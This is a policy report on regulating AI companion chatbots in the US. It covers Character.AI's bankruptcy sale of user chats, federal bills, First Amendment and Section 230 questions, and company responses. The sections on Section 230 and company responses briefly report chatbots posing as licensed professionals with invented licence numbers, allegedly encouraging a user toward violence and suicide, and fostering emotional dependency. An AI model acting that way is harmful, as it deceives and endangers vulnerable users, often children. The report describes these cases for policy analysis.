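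The company has agreed to two sales, which the court has yet to approve. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) gives the terms. Disney would pay $20 million for certain legal claims the company holds and a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of its intellectual property. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC would take over the app, the brand and the AI models for more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, of which $24.7 million is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). A court hearing is due on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete both sales around 31 December.

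The company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the judge agrees, a family with an unresolved claim cannot pursue the new owner for what happened before the sale. The contract that the buyer signed in November requires a court finding that the buyer has no liability for "any user interactions" that took place before the sale closes (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). The price has risen since then, and the other terms may have changed too.

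Claimants would have to seek payment from the sale proceeds, which include $44.7 million in cash. Lawyers, advisers and any lenders with security over the company's assets would be paid first. Families would share what remains with suppliers and other creditors, and a single serious injury claim can be worth many millions. Insurance may cover some claims. Bankruptcy does not normally protect other defendants, so a family could still sue Google or Character.AI's founders if it has a case against them.

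The bankruptcy pauses most private suits against the company, but bankruptcy law lets states continue cases that protect public health and safety, although they cannot collect money outside the bankruptcy. Kentucky and Pennsylvania can therefore still ask for orders. However, an order has little effect on a company that has sold its chatbot, and the buyer will presumably argue that the order does not bind it. Any penalties the states win would also compete with the families' claims for the same limited fund.

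This is a weakness in any system that relies on penalties after the harm. The $10 million from the California example would be an inconvenience to OpenAI, but it is also what Smirks and Pangs first offered for the whole Character.AI platform. For a company of that size, a large award may lead to bankruptcy, after which the victims receive only a fraction of the money and the chatbot keeps running under another owner.

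Character.AI's new owner will still have to obey the law from its first day. If the sale closes on 31 December, the companion laws in Washington, Oregon, Colorado and Connecticut and parts of Adam's Law will take effect the next day, as will New York's 2026 law if its January date holds. The states are worried about safeguards that no law yet requires. The Illinois Attorney General warned that Character.AI's limits on minors were voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them.

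### What happens to users' chats

The sale also covers private conversations from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that each chat comes with the user's profile and internet address, and with a risk score if the company had flagged the user. Some conversations are about self-harm or eating disorders, with characters posing as therapists or doctors.

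*Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) explains that bankruptcy law's special restrictions on selling personal data apply only if the company's privacy policy prohibited the transfer on the day the company filed for bankruptcy. In that case, a sale that breaks the policy needs a review by a privacy ombudsman, an independent person who advises the court. Character.AI told users in its policy that it did not sell personal information for money, but argued that the policy also allowed it to transfer data if it sold the business.

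The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, called the policy "opaque" and noted that the company had updated it in July 2026, while already looking for a buyer. The trustee asked for an ombudsman, and 39 states and the District of Columbia supported the request. On 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not require it.

Forty-two attorneys general then objected to the sale itself on 24 November. They were particularly suspicious of Smirks and Pangs, which had existed for one day when Character.AI chose it as the lead bidder. The company later disclosed that Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, was behind it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), the states objected that the deal would let the buyer ignore Character.AI's privacy promises, refuse deletion requests and hand the chats to another owner without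 telling anyone. They asked the court to reject the deal, or at least to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data.

They seem to have won part of this. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, the company promises not to give the buyer any accounts of users under 18 or any data associated with them. Adults' chats will move with the platform so that people can keep their characters and histories. The company denies that it is selling data to a data buyer and says that Smirks and Pangs will maintain its privacy standards.

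There is a reasonable case for moving adults' chats, because deleting them would cut some users off from companions they have talked to for years, and the closures in China show how painful that can be. But those users could be given a choice, whereas the November contract calls for a court order that moves their data "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". The promise about privacy standards would also be much more useful as a condition of the sale, because the judge could then enforce it.

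The exclusion for children also has gaps. A 15-year-old who registered as an adult will presumably be treated as one, and messages that a 19-year-old wrote at 16 may be treated as an adult's. To keep all children's chats out of the sale, the company would need to sort the data by the user's likely age at the time of each conversation, not only by the age now on the account.

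## Federal action and constitutional limits

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law on companion or mental health chatbots. The House had passed one bill with a section on chatbots, and Senate committees had approved several others. Any bill not enacted before this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### What the main bills would do

| Bill | Main duties | Age checks | Enforcement | State laws | Status |
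|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act, S. 3062 | No AI companions for under-18s; notices that a chatbot is neither human nor a licensed professional | Required | US and state attorneys general; up to $250,000 per violation | Stay if at least as protective | Approved by a Senate committee on 30 April 2026 |
| KIDS Act, H.R. 7757 (chatbot provisions) | AI notice for minors, crisis resources, "reasonable policies" on some harms | Not explicitly required | Federal and state officials | Stronger ones stay | Passed by the House on 29 June 2026 |
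| SAFE KIDS Act, S. 4855 | Risk assessments, yearly audits, crisis protocols, no fostering of unhealthy dependence | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Introduced on 23 June 2026 |
| CHAT Act 2.0 (Kim–Husted) | No romantic or manipulative conversations with minors; usage limits and parental notice | Required | Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general | Unconfirmed | Introduced in July 2026 |

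The GUARD Act is the strictest. Duball reports in *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate* that the committee approved it unanimously and that it would take effect 180 days after enactment. Its lead sponsor, Senator Josh Hawley, called its approach "very modest" and said it would not ban chatbots altogether.

How restrictive the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026) would be depends on its definition of a companion. The amended text covers a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction and meets one of several further criteria, such as that it "engages in interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user". An assistant that comforts a 16-year-old after a break-up could meet that test, and its operator would then have to make its responses less warm or block her from using it. Civil liberties groups have called the bill's language overly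 broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

The bill's examples of acceptable age checks include a verified identity document, a bank's record of the user's age, and age information from the device's operating system, provided that information comes from a verified document. California's device signal relies on the age someone enters at setup, so it would not fit the operating system example.

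The House's KIDS Act requires much less of operators. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* explains that the chatbot duties apply when a provider knew or "should have known" that a user was a minor. The provider would have to tell that user that the chatbot is an AI, offer crisis line details in response to prompts about suicide, and have policies on sexual exploitation, gambling, drugs, tobacco and alcohol, according to the same report. The version that a House committee considered in March would also have advised children to take a break after three hours and barred chatbots from posing as doctors or therapists, according to Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package*.

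Most state companion laws already go further than the KIDS Act, so the Act's effect on those laws matters more than the duties it imposes. Representative Frank Pallone, who negotiated the final text, called it "a floor, not the ceiling" in Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). But a coalition of 44 state attorneys general warned that the bill could limit their power to enforce stronger protections, as PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reported. Their worry is reasonable, because a state rule can differ from a federal one without being clearly stronger, and companies would have a reason to dispute whether it was.

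The SAFE KIDS Act, from Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff, resembles a national version of Adam's Law. According to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026), it would ban advertising to children and require audits every year, whereas California requires them every two years. News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) reports that a bill from Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted would set separate standards for educational, companion and health chatbots. The bill would also prohibit AI from giving minors crisis counselling. Unless the text defines counselling narrowly, this could discourage companies from letting chatbots discuss suicide at all, as California's wording might.

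Two other Senate bills have advanced further than either of these. On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee approved the CHATBOT Act and the Youth AI Privacy Act by voice vote, according to the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. The CHATBOT Act would require parental consent for a teenager's account and notice to a linked parent when the teenager is suicidal. The Youth AI Privacy Act would ban advertising to minors in chatbots and limit how long a chatbot may keep and use what they say. The committee removed a provision that would have let individuals sue under the privacy bill, as EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) noted.

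The senators disagreed about chatbot memory, much as New York and California did. Ted Cruz argued that parents should be able to allow a longer memory because it helps with tasks like learning a language, and Maria Cantwell replied that unlimited memory put children at risk (Liu (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*).

The two chambers disagree more seriously about social media. The Senate's Kids Online Safety Act would impose a duty of care, a general obligation to prevent harm to children, and the House left that duty out of the KIDS Act. The chatbot provisions are less controversial but are part of the same package. On the day of the House vote, *Kids' safety package wins House approval* (2026), an article republished by Rep. Lieu's office, called the package's chances of passing both chambers "dim".

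### The threat to state laws

The larger federal risk to state chatbot laws is preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and an attempt to add similar language to the annual defence bill later failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

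President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025. It created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, the ABA Journal reported. The order also directed officials to draft legislation overriding state AI laws, except child safety protections. The task force's instructions contain no such exception, so the department could in principle sue over rules for minors as well as over AI therapy bans.

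An executive order by itself cannot cancel a state law. The task force would have to convince a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law. It could argue that state AI laws burden interstate commerce, but the Supreme Court made that argument harder in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld a California law on pork that affected farmers across the country. The companion laws treat local and out-of-state companies alike, which also helps the states. The Justice Department does not appear to have sued over any chatbot law.

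The Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published as a discussion draft in June 2026, would probably not affect most state chatbot laws. For three years, it would block state laws on how companies develop AI models, but it would expressly exempt laws on how companies deploy or use them. Rules on notices, crisis protocols and time limits concern deployment. A state rule on how a company trains a model to behave with children would be more likely to be blocked, because training is part of development.

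A Senate draft reported in September 2026 would also have overridden state AI laws, while giving AI companies a duty of care and letting the government block unsafe models (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The effect of such a bill on chatbot laws would depend on how it defined a state AI law. If the definition covered any law that mentions AI, Congress could remove the crisis protocols without debating them.

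### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so it does not need a new law to pursue a company whose companion app deceives users. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions. It also asked how they make money from engagement, create characters, and limit harm to children.

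The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Such studies can take years and may end in a report, an enforcement case or nothing. More than a year later, the commission does not appear to have published any findings or brought a case from the study. The companies' answers would be useful to states because they could show how many users are at risk and what the companies knew.

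The FTC also sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI in October 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. That investigation concerns safety incidents and the risks of the most advanced models, and no reporting so far links it to companion products.

### Is a chatbot's reply speech?

The First Amendment limits how governments can restrict or compel speech. A court reviewing an AI companion law would therefore have to decide whether the amendment applies to text generated by AI rather than written by a person.

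The best-known ruling came in May 2025 in Megan Garcia's suit, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, Character.AI had asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment barred all the private injury claims. Judge Anne Conway, of a federal trial court in Florida, was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, saying the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count. She also allowed product liability claims to proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

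Judge Conway's ruling is narrower than many accounts suggest. She accepted that Character.AI could rely on its users' right to receive speech, and she did not hold that chatbot output is unprotected. As a trial court ruling, it does not bind other courts, and the case settled in January 2026 before an appeals court could review it.

In *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, Mei (2026) argues that current doctrine protects AI-generated content despite its harms, but regrets this result and wants courts to rethink the doctrine. The argument is plausible because users have a right to receive speech. A person who asks a chatbot about politics or sex has an interest in the answer whether or not the chatbot has any rights. If higher courts agree, whether the state laws survive will depend on what each provision does.

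### Compelled notices

A law that requires a company to say something can violate the First Amendment, just as a law restricting its speech can, but courts are more lenient when the required notice is factual. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state may require a business to give purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services if the notice is reasonably related to a legitimate aim, such as preventing deception, and is not unduly burdensome.

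A notice that a chatbot is not human fits this rule well, if courts apply the rule to chatbot conversations as well as advertising. But the free speech group FIRE objects to New York's reminders and likens them to earlier state attempts to regulate online speech. FIRE says the government's belief that chatbot speech is misleading does not entitle it to regulate that speech.

Current lawsuits over social media warnings show where the limit might lie. NetChoice sued New York on 13 November 2026 over a law that requires platforms to show state-written mental health warnings (Foster 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*). The group argues that the law, like a Colorado measure that a court has already blocked, compels companies to deliver the state's preferred message (Law360, *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*). California's and Minnesota's warning laws face similar challenges (Bilyk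 2026, *No 1st Amend exception for CA*; Law360, *Minn. Social Media Mandate Muzzles Sites, Says Tech Group*).

A notice that a companion such as Replika is software should be easier to defend than a warning about social media's effect on mental health, because that effect is disputed. Repeated reminders are somewhat harder to defend than a first notice, because a state would have to explain what deception they prevent. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, almost all participants already knew that they were talking to an AI. California's reminder that a child should take a break is also harder to defend because it is advice, not fact. California's rule for adults is probably the easiest to defend, since it applies only where a reasonable person would be misled.

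### Limits on what a chatbot may say

Laws that restrict speech because of its content normally face strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that the restriction serves a compelling interest and limits no more speech than necessary. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court used this test to strike down California's ban on selling violent video games to children. It held that children have free speech rights too and that interactive media get the same protection as books. The Court found California's evidence insufficient because the studies showed at most a correlation between violent games and aggression.

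*Brown* is a serious problem for New York's bans on flattery and personal opinions, since both depend on what the chatbot says. No long-term study shows that a chatbot's praise harms children. New York could point to the experiments on dependence and delusion, but these mostly involved adults and often found small effects.

The states have better arguments for the narrower bans. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that a government may restrict online what it may restrict in the physical world. An adult who sends sexual messages to a 13-year-old can go to prison, so it would be strange if a company had a constitutional right to sell software that does the same. The Supreme Court has also long allowed states to restrict children's access to material that is obscene by the standards for minors. Washington's ban on "suggestive dialogue" covers more than such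 material, and a court might require the state to read it narrowly.

The First Amendment limits how far states can restrict speech about suicide. In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), Minnesota's supreme court struck down the parts of a criminal law that banned advising or encouraging suicide, but upheld the ban on assisting one. By that reasoning, a ban on giving someone instructions for self-harm is safer from challenge than a ban on "normalizing" it, which Georgia's law includes. New Hampshire has gone beyond imposing a duty on operators and made it child endangerment for a chatbot to "facilitate, encourage, offer [or] solicit" self-harm, violence, illegal drug use or sexual conduct, the ABA Journal reports. The companies' strongest objection is that such wording could also cover a chatbot helping a teenager write a novel about suicide.

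Bans on falsely claiming to hold a licence are easy to defend, because they prevent a specific deception about a service. Bans on AI therapy itself are harder to defend. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the Supreme Court required close scrutiny of Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors as applied to a counsellor who only talks to clients. That law targeted one viewpoint, while Illinois and Nevada restrict who may provide therapy regardless of the views expressed. But a maker of self-help software could still argue that a state cannot turn ordinary advice into a licensed activity by calling it therapy.

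### Design rules

States would prefer courts to treat memory limits, notifications and session lengths as product features. A rule that applies regardless of what the chatbot says will usually face intermediate scrutiny, which is more lenient than strict scrutiny and requires the law to serve an important interest without restricting much more speech than needed.

Companies and states can both draw on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). The Supreme Court said that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts, but left open whether this is true of a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. Companies can argue that choosing a companion's personality is at least as expressive as arranging posts. States can answer that an app expresses no view when it pleads with a user simply because usage data show that pleading increases use.

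In September 2025 the federal appeals court for California made a similar distinction in *NetChoice v. Bonta*. It let the state enforce most of its limits on personalised social media feeds for children but blocked a rule on displaying "like" counts, because that rule singled out particular content. Adam's Law's limits on push notifications and daily use look more like the feed rules, while its ban on chatbots claiming to have feelings and most of New York's twelve features look more like the rule on likes.

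The risk assessments required by Adam's Law are another weak point. In an earlier case, also called *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same court blocked a California requirement that companies report on the risk of children seeing harmful material, because it made them give opinions about speech. California can reply that the assessments in Adam's Law cover injuries and privacy, but companies assessing psychological harm from a chatbot will often have to discuss what the chatbot says.

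xAI has brought two cases that could affect how courts see AI design. It sued Colorado over a law on algorithmic discrimination, arguing that developing a model is itself expressive, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. In July 2026 it sued Minnesota over a ban on tools that make fake nude images of real people (Levy and Ortutay (2026), in *Elon Musk’s xAI sues Minnesota over its first-in-the-nation law banning nudification technology*). If courts accept that building a model is protected expression, companies will use the same argument against rules on personas.

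### Age checks

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to check users' ages. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny because states may keep such material from children and the law burdened adults only incidentally.

The reasoning in *Paxton* clearly helps a state that requires age checks for a sexually explicit companion. It is less useful for a general-purpose assistant, where most conversations are lawful for children and adults would have to pass the check to get ordinary information. Georgia's duty, which depends on the risk of sexually explicit features, follows *Paxton* most closely. New York's law and the GUARD Act extend age checks well beyond sexual content and would need a broader ruling.

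In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Ohio, upheld an Ohio law that requires a parent's consent before a child under 16 can open a social media account. Masnick wrote on the blog Techdirt that the court had fallen for a "moral panic" about social media's effects on children, and he linked the ruling to *Paxton*. The ruling helps Adam's Law, which also gives parents control, since only they can loosen its default settings. *Brown* weighs against the law, because the Supreme Court doubted in that decision that a state may restrict children's access to speech in case their parents disapprove.

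The challengers' practical argument is that the laws threaten everyone else's privacy. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Roll Call that even the KIDS Act's "should have known" standard would push services to collect more information about age before anyone sued them. Ambrose objects that many chatbot bills copy age checks, content limits and bans that have not worked for social media. A state could answer the privacy objection with a method that keeps no identity data, an advantage of New York's deletion rule.

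### Why the courts have not ruled on a chatbot law

No company or trade group appears to have challenged a companion or therapy chatbot law in court. Most of the companion laws are not yet in force, and those in force require little that large companies do not already do. New York's 2026 law is the most likely to be challenged first because it is both broad and restrictive. NetChoice has already sued New York over much milder rules, and it predicted that the KIDS Act would also face a "First Amendment reckoning in court."

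*Moody* makes it harder to strike down a whole law before anyone enforces it, because the challenger must show that its unconstitutional applications outweigh its legitimate ones. A law that bans both flattery and sexual conversations with children has some legitimate applications, so a court may block only particular provisions. The process can also be slow. Five years after first blocking Florida's social media law, a judge described it as "literally impossible" to obey and still sent the case towards a trial, Masnick and Gellis' blog reported in June 2026. Operators may therefore have to comply with New York's vaguest terms for some time without knowing whether they are valid.

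### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from liability for information provided by someone else. For example, a family usually cannot sue a social network over another user's post. Section 230 also overrides inconsistent state laws, so it could block some claims under California's or Oregon's companion law as well as ordinary injury claims.

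It is unsettled whether Section 230 covers chatbots, because it does not protect a company that is responsible, even "in part", for creating or developing the information. Peart and colleagues note that, as of October 2025, no court had ruled on whether it covers AI-generated content. Character.AI did not rely on Section 230 in its motion against Garcia, so Judge Conway had no reason to decide the question.

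A company can argue for protection on the grounds that its model recombines text other people wrote, in response to a prompt the user wrote. This argument is stronger for some products than others. If a Character.AI user writes a character that claims to be a doctor, the description is clearly another person's information, and the company could say it only hosts it. But the model composes the character's replies, including the invented Pennsylvania licence number in Emilie's, which no user had supplied.

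The case against Section 230 protection for chatbots seems stronger, because a chatbot that tells a boy how to hide his plans from his parents produces a new message, while a search engine that shows a harmful web page passes on something that already existed. A claim over missing age checks or a missing notice may avoid Section 230, since it concerns the company's own conduct and does not treat the company as a publisher.

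Companies that defend a chatbot's replies as their own expression under the First Amendment risk contradicting themselves if they also invoke Section 230, which protects them only for information provided by someone else. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech and that Section 230 therefore did not protect them. Other courts may disagree, and a company could avoid the conflict by relying on its users' right to receive speech. The AI LEAD Act, a bill by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, could settle part of the question by applying product liability law to AI systems and letting victims sue developers, but Congress has not passed it.

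## How companies have responded

Companies have changed their products, mostly for children, and lobbied over the bills rather than challenging the chatbot laws in court. A few therapy apps also left a state or changed their wording. Most of the product changes came after a lawsuit or bad publicity and before any chatbot law required them.

### Changes to the products

*SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), a July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection of the California bill that became Adam's Law, lists many of the changes in the table.

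| Company | Change | What came first | Did a US chatbot law require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | No open-ended chat for under-18s, from 25 November 2025 | Several lawsuits | No |
| OpenAI | Parental controls, announced 2 September 2025 | The Raines' suit, a week earlier | No |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT for Teens, from 18 August 2026 | More lawsuits, and a California bill close to passing | Partly: California already required AI notices and break reminders for known minors |
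| Meta | Parental controls for its chatbots, announced 17 October 2025 | Press reports on its internal rules, and a federal inquiry | No |
| Google | Limits on Gemini's persona and content for under-18s, described in April 2026 | Unclear; Google says it acted on its own initiative | Partly, if Gemini is a companion chatbot in California |
| xAI | Kids Mode for Grok, announced 19 August 2025 | Unclear | No |
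| Replika | Age checks, 2023 | An order from Italy's data protection authority | No; the order was based on data protection law |

**Character.AI** went furthest by banning teenagers from talking to its chatbots. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reported the decision on 29 October 2025, sixteen days after California's governor signed SB 243. The ban goes beyond that law, which lets companies offer companions to children if they add notices and some safeguards. Australia's eSafety Commissioner says teenagers still have their own version of the app, with restricted chat features and a two-hour daily limit.

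The restriction works only if the company knows which users are under 18. Child safety advocates praised the move, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about the company's age checks. The minors' accounts revealed in the company's bankruptcy belong to users who gave an age under 18, so they do not show how many children had registered as adults and could keep using the service as before.

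Cutting children off was also risky. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* quoted Jodi Halpern, a bioethics professor at UC Berkeley, warning that children who had to detach from a companion too quickly might be at risk of self-harm or suicide. Character.AI imposed interim restrictions and gave just under four weeks' notice, at least twice what users of Doubao and Qwen got in China. That was still short for a child who had talked to the same character every day for a year.

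**OpenAI** announced its first parental controls a week after the Raines sued. Parents would be able to link their account to a teenager's, turn off memory and chat history, and receive an alert if the system detected acute distress. Semafor's *Uncommon bonds* suggested that companies making such changes might also hope to ward off federal regulation. OpenAI later added age prediction, which estimates whether a user is under 18.

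OpenAI also had a commercial reason to separate adults from children. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

ChatGPT for Teens combines these measures. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), users who say they are 13 to 17, or whom the system estimates to be under 18, get this version automatically. It must not talk romantically with them, make them rely on it emotionally or suggest that it is conscious or can feel. It reminds teenagers to take breaks and steers them towards working through their homework when they seem to want only the answer. Parents with linked accounts can set quiet hours and receive alerts in some high-risk situations, which now include eating disorders. Ticong (2026) notes in *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT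 Works for Teens* that parents cannot read private chats.

Automatic enrolment is the most useful part of ChatGPT for Teens, because it protects children whose parents have never opened the settings. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* quotes Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, as saying a teenager does not need to create a new account or change anything. The system will still misjudge some ages, as all age-estimation methods do.

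The headline of Ortutay (2026), *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn’t talk about sex or suicide*, goes further than OpenAI's own description. The company describes safeguards "designed to reduce exposure" to harmful content, including on self-harm. This is probably a better policy, because a chatbot that refused to discuss suicide at all would fail the teenagers who most need an answer.

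ChatGPT for Teens also falls short of what California will require from July 2027. OpenAI's announcement describes break reminders and quiet hours that parents can set, but not the default limits on sessions and daily use that Adam's Law requires. Age prediction will meet New York's requirements only if the state's attorney general approves it as a method.

OpenAI has started publishing results from its own tests of how its models handle sensitive conversations with under-18s. The results help compare one model with the next, but they do not show whether the age prediction works or how many teenagers the alerts have helped. When eight states sued the company eight weeks after the launch, it replied that no system is perfect, Stanciuc reported.

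**Meta** let parents see summaries of their children's chats, set daily time limits and exercise some control over which chatbots a teenager can use. The company had been answering questions for the previous two months about its internal rules on romantic exchanges between its chatbots and children. A spokesperson told Semafor that Meta's policies prohibited sexualised role-play between adults and minors, and blamed "erroneous and inconsistent" notes in an internal document.

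**Google** says it designed Gemini to help prevent claims of sentience and the simulation of human-like relationships with under-18s. It also says its longstanding practice is to immediately refer users of any age who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. In March 2026 a father sued Google, alleging that Gemini had encouraged his son to plan a mass-casualty attack and later to kill himself, according to Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026). In the Singapore-led tests with simulated suicidal users, Gemini was safer than the companion apps but less safe than GPT-5.5.

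**xAI**'s Kids Mode filters mature content and uses a PIN to stop children from turning the filters off, but it helps only if an adult sets it up. In the same tests, the standard version of Grok was about as harmful as the companion apps, so a suicidal 16-year-old using it may get little protection.

**Replika** added age checks only after Italy's regulator blocked it. The regulator later found the checks deficient, and the app still did badly in the 2026 suicide tests.

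### Google and the bills in six states

In early 2026, legislators in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska introduced chatbot bills that closely resembled Oregon's law but were easier on companies. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* identified three main differences. The bills limited who could sue and narrowly defined when an operator counted as knowing that a user was a child. All but Georgia's also exempted chatbots built into another service, which could have left some Google and Meta products outside the rules.

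Google backed the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona. It is less certain whether Google wrote them. Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance, a youth campaign group, told Hawaii's legislature that Big Tech lobbyists had probably written the bill there, since identical text was appearing across the country. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, told the publication Transformer that he had not seen a model bill, but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see". Google did not respond to Transformer's questions.

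Legislators also copy from each other on their own. Sean Camacho, who sponsored Colorado's bill, told The Colorado Sun that it incorporated parts of other states' laws. So the shared wording is good evidence of a common source, but it doesn't prove that the source was Google.

On 1 April 2026, Google testified in support of Hawaii's SB 3001, calling the bill "thoughtful and effective", but asked for amendments that would have weakened it considerably. One would have restored a list of exemptions that an earlier committee had removed, and another would have deleted a paragraph on what chatbots may do with minors.

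According to Hawaii's *Testimony of the Department of the Attorney General* (2026), filed for the same hearing, that paragraph required reasonable measures against manipulative techniques meant to foster emotional dependency, including simulated exclusivity and pressure to keep talking. Tobin's group had just persuaded another committee to add protections of this kind, borrowing partly from Washington's law.

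Google's request to remove the whole paragraph is hard to reconcile with the rest of its testimony, which says that Gemini's safeguards help prevent minors from becoming emotionally dependent. Google may have objected to the drafting. The attorney general's office also complained that the bill did not define "emotional dependency", but it proposed adding a definition and removing one redundant line rather than the whole paragraph.

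The exemptions had wider support. CTIA, which represents the wireless industry, argued that without them the bill would cover bots that answer billing questions. That is a fair complaint, but the exemptions it wanted restored also covered voice assistants on consumer devices and chatbots built into other apps, which have little to do with billing.

The results varied. Hawaii enacted its law without the exemptions for business uses and narrow functions. Nebraska's LB 1185 stalled, but the exemption for features of larger apps became law in LB 525. Colorado adopted many exemptions, which may end up defining its law (Fox and Shah, 2026, *Colorado's New Chatbot Law May Be Defined By Its Carveouts*). Arizona's governor vetoed the state's bill.

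### OpenAI and the California ballot measure

OpenAI's position in California changed greatly in a year. In August 2025 it was among the companies pressing the White House and Congress to stop states from regulating AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). Its lobbyists also opposed AB 1064, the strict bill on children's chatbots that Common Sense Media sponsored and Governor Newsom vetoed that October, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety*. Newsday reported that the industry argued the bill would take away AI tutors and tools that could detect early signs of dyslexia.

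After the veto, Common Sense Media planned to put its rules to voters, and OpenAI planned a rival measure. Under both measures, whichever won more votes would prevail. OpenAI's version largely repeated existing law, while Common Sense Media's contained new bans, according to CalMatters (2026). A voter who wanted to protect children could easily have supported both without realising that one might cancel the other.

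The two sides merged their measures on 9 January 2026. The joint text would have required age assurance and parental controls, banned advertising aimed at children, and barred chatbots from fostering emotional dependency or simulating romance with children, according to Common Sense Media (2026). OpenAI therefore accepted much more than its own measure contained. Some advocates told LAist that OpenAI probably negotiated because it feared a ban like the one in AB 1064.

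Another critic argued that using a ballot measure would benefit the company, because the legislature would need a two-thirds vote to change the law if voters approved it. That could have made it hard to update rules written for the chatbots of 2026, a serious problem when the technology changes so quickly. The partners later halted the effort, and Adam's Law built on their proposal.

On 28 August 2026, ten days after launching ChatGPT for Teens, OpenAI wrote to Newsom that it "strongly supports" the bill. OpenAI's *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) presents the bill as building on the company's existing safety measures. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the law could become a national standard.

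OpenAI had good business reasons for this change. As Eichen and Leong explain, the law makes operators either determine every user's age or treat everyone as a child, and OpenAI had already built an age-prediction system. A smaller rival would have to build or buy one. Supporting a law named after a boy whose parents are suing the company may also have helped its reputation. OpenAI's support is therefore weak evidence that the rules are strict.

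### What the trade groups wanted changed

Most trade groups opposed Adam's Law unless the legislature amended it. California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a letter from a coalition of business groups in April, called the bill "an important step in the right direction" and welcomed the return of the debate from the ballot to the legislature. By July the coalition had a long list of objections, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarised:

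- Children differ so much that nobody could say what causes severe psychological harm to "a reasonable child".
- The ban on "excessively sycophantic" replies was subjective, and the word itself was pejorative.
- Publishing risk assessments would discourage frank internal discussion and invite lawsuits.
- Each missed notice would count as a separate violation, and prosecutors could seek punitive damages without showing harm.

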